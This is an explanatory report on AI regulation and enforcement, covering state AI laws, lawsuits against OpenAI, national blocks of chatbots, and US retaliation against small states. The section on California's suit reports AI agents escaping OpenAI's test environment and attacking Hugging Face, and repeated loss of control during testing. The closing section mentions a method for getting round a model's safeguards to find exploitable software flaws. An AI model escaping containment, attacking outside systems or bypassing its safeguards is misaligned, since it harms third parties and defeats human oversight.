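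Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold. It differs mostly in what it requires of developers, who fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047.

### Enforcement so far

The RAISE Act's requirements are not yet in force, but New York is preparing to enforce them. The oversight office opened its registration portal in November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

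California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and what companies publish is the easiest part to check. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently, and the law added penalties for stopping.

Breaches are much harder for outsiders to detect. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely when a company writes the rules that bind it. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach, and he has to do so in court.

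### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a different matter. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

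The complaint's title page cites two general laws and not SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public when it promised that its tests were secure. The second, public nuisance law, has been in the state's Civil Code since 1872 and covers conditions that endanger a whole community. The complaint alleges a danger to anyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

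SB 53 would have been a weak basis for the case. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack, so it probably did not count as a critical safety incident unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The same is true of most of the other 80 episodes. SB 53's transparency rules are also enforceable only through fines, whereas nuisance law lets a judge order a company to remove the danger. The state can still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats violations of most other laws as unfair competition.

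California Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. On November 22, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). As of December 5, the case was less than three weeks old and Bonta had not yet proven any of his claims.

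If the plaintiff wins, the court's order could restrict advanced AI more than SB 53 does. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to keep experimental models off the internet or to monitor every test. Moving its computers to Texas probably would not free OpenAI from the order, which would apply to the company itself.

On November 12, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development. Much of their case consists of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

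The groups face a harder task than Bonta. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves, and a judge may well think that stopping an industry is a job for legislators. Still, a ruling in their favour would come closer to a binding halt than anything California's legislature has passed.

A state can sue a developer based elsewhere. Florida sued OpenAI before California did, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first such case by a state. Boone counts at least eight states that were already suing over harm from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. These suits mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on local users. Florida's courts can rule on those effects, but they would have more trouble justifying an order about how OpenAI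 tests unreleased models in California.

### Does California set the rule for the country?

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then rewrote its own law to resemble California's, and Illinois has a law, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027. A large state could also set the national rule even if no other state copied it, if companies found it simpler to follow that state's rule everywhere.

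A publication rule in one state reaches the others almost automatically. A framework on a company's website is as visible in Maine as in Los Angeles, and a developer usually releases the same model across the country, so it has no reason to write a separate system card for each state. The law firm Cooley thinks a single compliance programme for California and New York is feasible, but that is a lawyer's view of what companies could do. National publication also does not prove that California's law caused it, because the largest developers were publishing before the law existed. A developer that published little before 2026 and much more afterwards would be better evidence.

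Other duties have mainly local effects. Incident reports go to the state that requires them, and only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The law's whistleblower rule matters mainly where a developer's staff work.

### The same statute in Vermont

Vermont has about 650,000 people and no frontier developer. Its residents can already read everything that developers publish under California's SB 53. If Vermont passed an identical law, the state would also receive confidential reports from developers and could fine them for false statements. The law would protect whistleblowers too, but they probably do not live in Vermont.

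How much a developer would care depends on what it earns in the state. The table assumes that a company earns all its revenue in the United States, in proportion to each state's population.

| State | Share of US population | Revenue there, company earning $500 million | Revenue there, company earning $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 11.6% | $58 million | $2.3 billion |
| New York | 5.8% | $29 million | $1.2 billion |
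| Vermont | 0.19% | $0.95 million | $38 million |

A developer just over the revenue threshold would earn less in Vermont in a year than the maximum fine for one violation, so it might reasonably stop selling there. The larger company would probably comply, since sending Vermont a copy of a report it already writes for California costs very little. But this holds only while Vermont's requirements match California's. If Vermont demanded a special audit, or the safeguards in SB 1047, it would be asking developers to change their practices nationwide for access to 0.19 percent of the market.

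Vermont may be able to get the reports without passing a law like California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act lets the state's office share incident reports and risk summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion. SB 53 lists California's legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" as recipients, but the last term probably does not cover agencies in other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel. Vermont would depend on New York's willingness to share the reports and would need to keep them out of its public records.

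A Vermont statute would let the state's attorney general act on a false safety claim if California's chose not to. Vermont may already have much of that power under its consumer protection law, the sort of law that Florida has used.

### The patchwork objection

Opponents of state AI laws argue that developers will face a patchwork of conflicting duties. In his December 2025 order, President Trump warned of "50 discordant State" standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Each new definition or deadline requires legal work, and a company might have to report the same incident many times while still trying to contain it.

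Another objection is democratic, since a California law that changes how a developer trains models in Texas leaves Texans with a rule that nobody they elected wrote. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit may help the act survive legal challenges. The limit excludes few major models, however, because nearly all of them have users in New York.

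States reply that somebody has to act while Congress does not. In November 2025 a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a proposed override of state AI laws. They argued that states must be free to apply existing laws and develop new ones to address the risks of AI, especially to children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). California and New York have also tried to reduce duplication by letting their regulators accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

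The states have the better argument on the two current laws. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and one framework can satisfy both states. Complying with one law never requires breaking the other. Compliance does add costs, but they are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The objection would be stronger if all fifty states passed laws like SB 1047. Auditors in different states could disagree about whether the same model was safe to release, and one state's conditions on training would affect users everywhere. Audits and training conditions would also restrict advanced AI the most, so the objection is strongest when a state tries to do more than require companies to publish information.

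## Blocking an AI system from a national market

A developer could stop selling in Vermont and lose little revenue. Most countries are bigger markets, and their governments can also order internet providers and banks to help keep a foreign AI product out. Almost any sovereign state can try this, even if it has no AI developer or data centre on its territory. Several have done so since 2023, always against a product that people were already using. Under its nuclear-free law, by contrast, New Zealand decides whether to admit each foreign warship before it arrives.

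### How a government keeps a product out

The simplest method is to order the company to block local users, which the company can do within hours. The government needs no technology of its own, but the method works only if the company has a reason to comply.

Governments can also try to have an AI system's app removed from app stores. Apple and Google run a separate store for each country, so they can withdraw an app in one country alone. Both have staff and revenue almost everywhere, so they may obey where the developer would not. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content under EU law. Removing an app stops new downloads, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working.

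Internet providers hold local licences, so they have strong reason to obey a government's order to block an AI product. A provider can refuse to look up the product's web address, or it can drop all traffic to the computers behind that address. Customers can often defeat the first method by changing a setting on their device, and the second can cut off unrelated websites that share the same computers. Neither stops someone who connects through another country with a virtual private network (VPN).

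A government can also forbid banks and card companies from processing payments to the developer. This hurts a business that relies on subscriptions but does little against a free chatbot.

The narrowest measure is banning the system from government phones and computers. The state owns these devices, so it can check what its staff install. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on February 4, 2025, a few days after Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies not to use it. Private citizens in both countries could still use DeepSeek.

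### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.

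OpenAI carried out the block itself, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

The Garante and OpenAI met by video on April 5, and six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of them. It had to explain publicly how it used personal data in training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT, and let people object to this use. It had to correct false statements about people, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age. The other two conditions, which had later deadlines, were a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers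 and the internet.

DW reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, four weeks after the block began. OpenAI had added an online opt-out form and showed people an expanded privacy policy before they registered. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, so they also reached users in countries that had not ordered any.

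The Garante had won a real concession, but one that took little work to grant. The first seven conditions mostly required web pages and forms, and the age check accepted whatever age a user typed. None of the nine conditions concerned what the model could do.

### The fine that failed

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT came back. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million for five alleged violations, including failing to run the information campaign, and ordered a new campaign lasting six months.

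Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on March 18. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of that establishment. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its formal case. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent the case to the Irish regulator, but did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

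In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga reject the court's reasoning. They doubt that Ireland can punish OpenAI for what it did before its subsidiary existed, and if Ireland cannot, nobody can. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, adds that other foreign companies could also launch first and choose a regulator later. When the court published its reasons in May, the Garante could still appeal.

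OpenAI changed the product within four weeks of the block, while the fine took nineteen months to issue and changed nothing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits pressure from regulators with improvements that companies would not have made voluntarily. That may slightly overstate the regulators' influence on OpenAI, which had incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order and so was already preparing to operate under European regulators.

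### DeepSeek obeys in part

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the download charts in January 2025, and Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, asked the company what it did with personal data. The app disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores on January 29, before any order against it, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and blocked the service on January 30, according to its *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The lawyer D'Ottavio, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, describes the order as definitive, unlike the provisional order against ChatGPT.

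Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already installed the app could still use it and that the website still opened in Italy. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, later recorded that DeepSeek had withdrawn the app voluntarily and had no offices outside China. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum article described the company as effectively excluded from the Italian market. That is fair for the app stores, but it seems too strong for a service that people could open in a browser.

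DeepSeek was more cooperative with AGCM, which had accused it of failing to warn users that the chatbot could produce false information. After months of talks, it agreed to tackle the problem and to launch an Italian version, its first country-specific one, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). Adding a warning is a small change, but to satisfy the Garante, DeepSeek would have had to accept that EU privacy law governs a service it runs from China.

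South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads there at the regulator's request, after admitting that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law. The company appointed a local representative and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores in late April.

### Three countries block Grok

At the start of 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia announced on January 10 that it would restrict access (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and Malaysia followed the next day. The two were the first countries to block Grok (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*), and the Philippines soon did the same. Until then xAI had done little about the problem, according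 to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

Malaysia's communications regulator also hired lawyers to begin legal proceedings, but it restored access after nearly two weeks, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported. Indonesia lifted its block on February 1. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* reported that X, the Musk-owned social network that carries Grok, had given Indonesia a written commitment to prevent misuse. xAI had also promised the Philippines a local version with "total exclusion of pornographic content". ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported that regulators would keep watching the platform. Marketing-Interactive reported that an Indonesian official threatened to reimpose the ban if the platform broke the rules.

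The three blocks probably sped up these promises, but they were not the only pressure on xAI. The EU opened an investigation in late January, and the images were embarrassing everywhere. The promises did not mean xAI had accepted regulation of such images in general. Six months later, it sued Minnesota over the state's nudification ban.

### What the ban did to Italian programmers

Italy's ban on ChatGPT gave economists a natural experiment, because it cut off one country overnight while neighbouring countries kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy over the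 same days after the ban. Anything that affected all three countries alike, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out.

In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release a finished version of a program. The share doing so on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from its usual level of about 2.4 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect over the next three working days. Their other measures of output did not change significantly even in the first two days, and programmers who listed no organisation were unaffected.

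They also looked for signs that people were evading the ban, and used the rest of the EU to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs jumped by 52 points on a scale where 100 is the busiest day, and the increase faded over the next three. Use of Tor bridges rose by about a tenth. Tor is a network that hides where its users are, and bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder to block. Searching for a VPN does not prove that someone installed one, but both measures are consistent with people evading the ban.

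A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. It no longer found an overall fall in output, although Italian users closed fewer of the reported problems in their projects. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and projects accepted more of their changes. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors that took time to find and fix. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the older result as evidence that the ban badly hurt programmers.

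In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Italian output was 6.4 percent lower during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Output fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

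The two teams therefore disagree about whether the ban helped or hurt novices. The short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found an overall fall even in the first week. The teams used different comparison countries and defined novices differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mainly recorded whether someone produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much, so a programmer who slowed down without stopping would show up more clearly in Bonabi and colleagues' data.

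Either way the loss was modest, at most about 6 percent of programmers' public output for a month. But ChatGPT was then only four months old, and GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI technology, stayed available. Programmers now rely on AI for much more of their work, so a similar block today would presumably reduce their output more and give them a stronger reason to evade it.

A block is probably harder to evade at work than at home, because many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out. That does little to help a government worried about misuse, since someone who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to ask from an office computer.

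### Development abroad and copies at home

A national block takes away a developer's customers in that country but does not stop it from training models. Italy produces about 2 percent of the world's economic output. If OpenAI's revenue had been distributed across countries in proportion to output, Italy's four-week ban would have cost it about 0.16 percent of a year's sales. On the same assumption, a permanent block by New Zealand would cost a developer roughly 0.2 percent of its annual sales.

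Removing an app from stores does not stop people from running an open-weight model. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its leading model, nine days before its app left the Italian stores. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each a copy needs about 670 gigabytes of memory, which a single well-equipped server can provide. DeepSeek also published much smaller, less capable versions that run on a laptop. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud service on January 29, the day the app disappeared in Italy.

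Whether open weights defeat a block depends on what the government was trying to prevent. The Garante wanted to keep Italians' personal data away from DeepSeek, and open weights help with that because a copy of the model on an Italian server sends the company nothing. A government that feared what the model could teach someone to do would have gained almost nothing by blocking the website. It could order providers to block the pages that offer the weights, but copies spread quickly to other sites.

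### When companies gave way

The last four years offer only a few cases to compare. The shares of world output below are rough figures for 2024.

| Block | Share of world output | What the government wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | 2.1% | Privacy notices, opt-outs, an age check | OpenAI made most of the changes within four weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek, from 2025 | 2.1% | Compliance with EU privacy law | App withdrawn, website still reachable |
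| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | 1.6% | Compliance with Korean privacy law | DeepSeek changed its policy, and the app returned after ten weeks |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok, 2026 | 2% together | An end to sexual images made without consent | Promises from X and xAI within about three weeks |

Market size does not explain these results, since OpenAI gave way to Italy and DeepSeek mostly did not. OpenAI sold subscriptions in Europe and was setting up a company there. DeepSeek gave its chatbot away, so losing Italian users cost it little money, and it had less reason to fear a fine because it had no offices outside China.

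How much a government demands of the developer seems to matter more. OpenAI could write privacy notices and xAI could filter images in a few weeks, without retraining a model or removing an ability that most customers wanted. A government that objected to a model's biology or hacking abilities would be asking for much more, and the developer might prefer to leave the country.

It also helped that other countries took similar action. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted within days of one another, and Malaysia, with about 0.4 percent of world output, would probably have had a harder time alone. Italy acted first against ChatGPT, but regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states soon opened their own investigations under the same EU law. OpenAI could expect the same objections across a market of 450 million people.

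None of the countries in the table is a small state. The least populous, Malaysia, has about 35 million people. Ireland, with about 5.4 million, has the best record among small states, although it did not block any AI system. In June 2024 its regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. In August the regulator went to court to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article.

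Ireland could do this because both companies have their European head offices in Dublin, which makes its regulator their lead privacy authority for the whole EU. Much of Ireland's power comes from this lead-authority rule, which is also why Italy lost its case against OpenAI. Ireland may be reluctant to use that power against companies that bring it jobs and tax. According to PPC Land, the privacy group noyb says Ireland has collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it has issued to large companies. Ireland's settlement with X also covered only one source of training data, and xAI went on developing Grok with other sources.

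## What retaliation and lost access cost

Ireland risks losing jobs and tax revenue. A small government that restricts a great power's navy or most valuable companies may also face retaliation. New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships is the best-documented case, because the United States openly penalised an ally and kept some of the penalties for decades.

### What the United States cut

The United States and New Zealand had been allies since 1951 under ANZUS, a defence treaty that also includes Australia. After New Zealand refused entry to the USS *Buchanan* in February 1985, Washington cancelled the treaty's exercises, stopped sharing intelligence and suspended naval manoeuvres in the area, according to *U.S. May End Treaty, New Zealand Is Warned* (Omang, 1985).

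As David Lange's government prepared to put the ban into law in late 1985, Paul Wolfowitz, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, told New Zealand television that the United States would probably end its commitment to defend the country. He also said New Zealand would lose access to American military technology and to officials who could help with trade problems, but he ruled out formal economic sanctions. The United States formally suspended its defense commitment in August 1986, ten months before Parliament passed the Act.

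Other American allies barred nuclear weapons from their territory but let US ships visit without asking what they carried. One official told Omang that the United States could accept a law that let the Prime Minister bar ships, as long as the law's criteria did not reveal which ships were nuclear. The United States therefore penalised New Zealand largely for how it enforced its ban. Japan had a similar rule and faced no penalty, but American ships had carried nuclear weapons into its harbours.

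### Why officials wanted an example made

New Zealand's ports mattered little to the US military, but the US reacted strongly to the ban because officials feared that more valuable allies would copy it. Cronic documents this fear in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, using declassified papers from the CIA and the National Security Council. Losing access to Australia would have weakened the American position in the Indian Ocean. A National Security Council report warned that the Soviet Union would see more reason to "promote disunity among our allies" and less reason to negotiate arms reductions.

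President Reagan still called New Zealand a friend and avoided punishing it economically. U.S. intelligence officials expected the dispute to end if New Zealand reversed its policy.

American officials based the penalty on the harm they might suffer if other countries copied the policy, and gave little weight to losing Auckland as a port of call. A small state therefore cannot assume that it is too unimportant to punish. If great powers reason the same way about AI, they will retaliate more against a rule that other governments seem likely to copy than against one they seem unlikely to copy, even if both do the same damage to developers.

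### How long the penalties lasted

| What the United States withheld | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Joint naval exercises | February 1985 | 2012, when New Zealand rejoined RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise in the Pacific |
| Full intelligence cooperation | February 1985 | August 2009 |
| Regular cabinet-level contact | 1986 | 1990 for a first meeting, 1994 as general policy |
| Use of American naval bases by New Zealand warships | Mid-1980s | 2012 |
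| The security guarantee | August 1986 | Still formally suspended |

The 2009 date for the return of intelligence sharing comes from an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published. The earlier cut was probably less complete than the public believed. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in *Secret Power* (1996) that New Zealand's agency for intercepting communications kept working closely with its American counterpart.

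Relations improved gradually. New Zealand sent troops to the American-led war in Afghanistan in 2001. The two governments signed a declaration of partnership in Wellington in 2010 and a defence cooperation agreement in Washington in 2012. The *Sampson*'s visit in 2016 ended the last visible part of the dispute. Although New Zealand never changed its Act, after about thirty years the United States had restored most of what it had cut.

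### France and the butter quota

France put pressure on New Zealand's trade, which the United States had chosen not to do. In the mid-1980s France was still testing nuclear weapons at Moruroa Atoll in the South Pacific, and New Zealand was one of the loudest critics of the tests. On July 10, 1985, French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. A New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents to ten years in prison.

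France wanted New Zealand to return the two French agents it had jailed over the 1985 bombing of the Rainbow Warrior. In early 1986 it held up some New Zealand goods, including lamb brains, which had few other buyers. The larger threat was to butter, because New Zealand's sales to Britain depended on a quota set by the European Community, where France had a vote.

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN secretary-general, ruled on the dispute in July 1986 at both governments' request. France had to apologise, pay US$7 million and stop opposing the butter quota for the next two years. In return, New Zealand handed over the agents, who were to spend three years on a French atoll in the Pacific, but France took both home early.

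French pressure worked within a year, while three decades of American penalties did not change New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships. But France asked for much less. New Zealand could release two prisoners without giving up its nuclear policy, and it got an apology and compensation in return.

### Was the price high?

Many Americans thought New Zealand deserved harsher treatment. Cronic quotes Guy Molinari, a New York congressman, complaining that the country wanted "all the benefits of the alliance without sharing in any of the risks". Lange replied to such critics that he had expected consequences and that his policy opposed nuclear weapons, not America.

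Gerald Hensley ran the Prime Minister's Department under Lange, and his history of the dispute, *Friendly Fire* (2013), blames much of the break on Lange's handling of it. If Hensley is right, a better negotiator might have kept both the ban and more of the alliance. That is doubtful, because the United States insisted that New Zealand not sort ships by nuclear status, and any seriously enforced ban would have required sorting them.

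The political scientist Amy Catalinac argued in 2010 that New Zealand was seeking more autonomy from the United States. On that view, the government wanted some of what is counted as a cost. Later defence budgets give this argument some support. New Zealand spent about 2 percent of its output on defence in the mid-1980s and little more than 1 percent by 2000, so its governments evidently did not think they had to pay to replace the American guarantee. But the end of the Cold War explains some of the fall, and continued defence ties with Australia made it cheaper to do without the United States.

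Nobody attacked New Zealand in those years, but the guarantee could still have been valuable, as fire insurance is for a house that never burns down. The trade costs are just as hard to measure. Australia got a free-trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 2005. New Zealand wanted one too but did not get it. The nuclear policy was one reason, and others included New Zealand's opposition to the Iraq war and American dairy farmers' fear of its exports. Economists also dispute how much Australia gained from its agreement.

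Overall, the losses look moderate for a country with a friendly neighbour and no hostile ones. A state that faced a direct threat, or that depended partly on American money as Palau does, would have lost far more from the same rule.

### Digital taxes withdrawn in 2025

Washington's recent disputes with smaller countries over technology have mostly been about money. A digital services tax takes a share of the revenue that large online companies earn from a country's users. It falls on Google, Amazon and Meta, which are among the largest AI developers and investors. Although the tax doesn't restrict AI, it is therefore the closest recent test of how the United States reacts when a smaller country legislates against these companies.

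Canada's digital services tax was 3 percent of revenue above $20 million from Canadian users. The first payment, which also covered earlier years, would have cost American companies more than $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Canada caves to Trump on digital services tax*. President Trump called off trade talks on Friday, June 27, 2025. Canada dropped the tax that Sunday, hours before it was due to take effect, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025). The government said it did so "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement" in the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025).

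The two governments aimed for a deal by July 21 and missed the date. On August 1 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods that fall outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. In October he broke off the talks again, this time over a television advertisement from the province of Ontario. Canada had given up the revenue to restart talks and gained little beyond the talks themselves.

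New Zealand had gone first, on May 20, 2025, when its government withdrew a bill for a 3 percent tax that the previous Labour government had introduced in 2023. NZ Herald's *NZ scraps $100m a year tax after Donald Trump's 'extortion' claims* (2025) linked the decision to Trump's threats of retaliation. Revenue Minister Simon Watts instead said that New Zealand preferred a global solution through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to RNZ's *Labour slams 'big tax breaks' for tech giants* (2025). Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, saw no evidence that a global solution was coming. Trump's announcement in January that the OECD's existing tax deal had no force in the United States supported Hipkins's view.

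New Zealand Labour Party (2025) quotes the official forecast that the tax would raise NZ$479 million over the forecast period and NZ$146 million a year after that. The yearly figure is about NZ$28 per resident, or 0.03 percent of national output.

Retaliation could easily have cost more. New Zealand sells the United States about NZ$9 billion of goods a year, so an extra five points of tariff would cost exporters about NZ$450 million a year if sales held steady and they bore all of it. On those figures, giving up the tax made financial sense if it lowered the chance of such a tariff by at least 32 percentage points or so (146 ÷ 450), or about 65 points if American buyers bore half the tariff. In August 2025 the United States raised New Zealand's tariff from 10 to 15 percent anyway.

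Both governments retreated before they had collected any tax. Britain had collected a 2 percent digital services tax since 2020 and kept it in its May 2025 trade deal with the United States. Britain is a larger market, but a tax that already raises revenue may also be easier to defend than one whose revenue is only forecast.

### Limits written into trade deals

The United States has also asked its partners to promise not to pass certain rules. The harm from these promises is less visible than a tariff's, because they take away options that a later government might want.

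| Partner | Date | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025 | Not to charge online companies fees for using telecom networks |
| Malaysia | October 2025 | Not to tax digital services in ways that discriminate against American companies, and to consult Washington before some digital trade deals with other countries |
| South Korea | November 2025 | Not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on online platforms and network fees |

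None of these promises is aimed at AI safety rules. South Korea's comes closest to being a problem, because an AI rule that applied only to the largest models would fall mainly on American companies, and Washington could call that discrimination. The complaint would be weak, since California's law also applies only to the largest models, but a government that depends on American goodwill may not want to risk it.

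The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars the three governments from requiring access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still demand code for a specific investigation. A Canadian law that required every developer to open its model to inspectors before release might breach this clause. It is unsettled whether a model's trained parameters, which are numbers rather than code people wrote, count as source code.

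In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The chip restrictions would withhold civilian technology that whole economies use, whereas New Zealand lost access to military technology in 1985.

### Eighteen days without the best models

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could withhold AI models as well as chips. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5.

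Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). By several accounts, it was the first export control on particular AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

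Because it could not check anyone's nationality, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models kept working.

The government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases.

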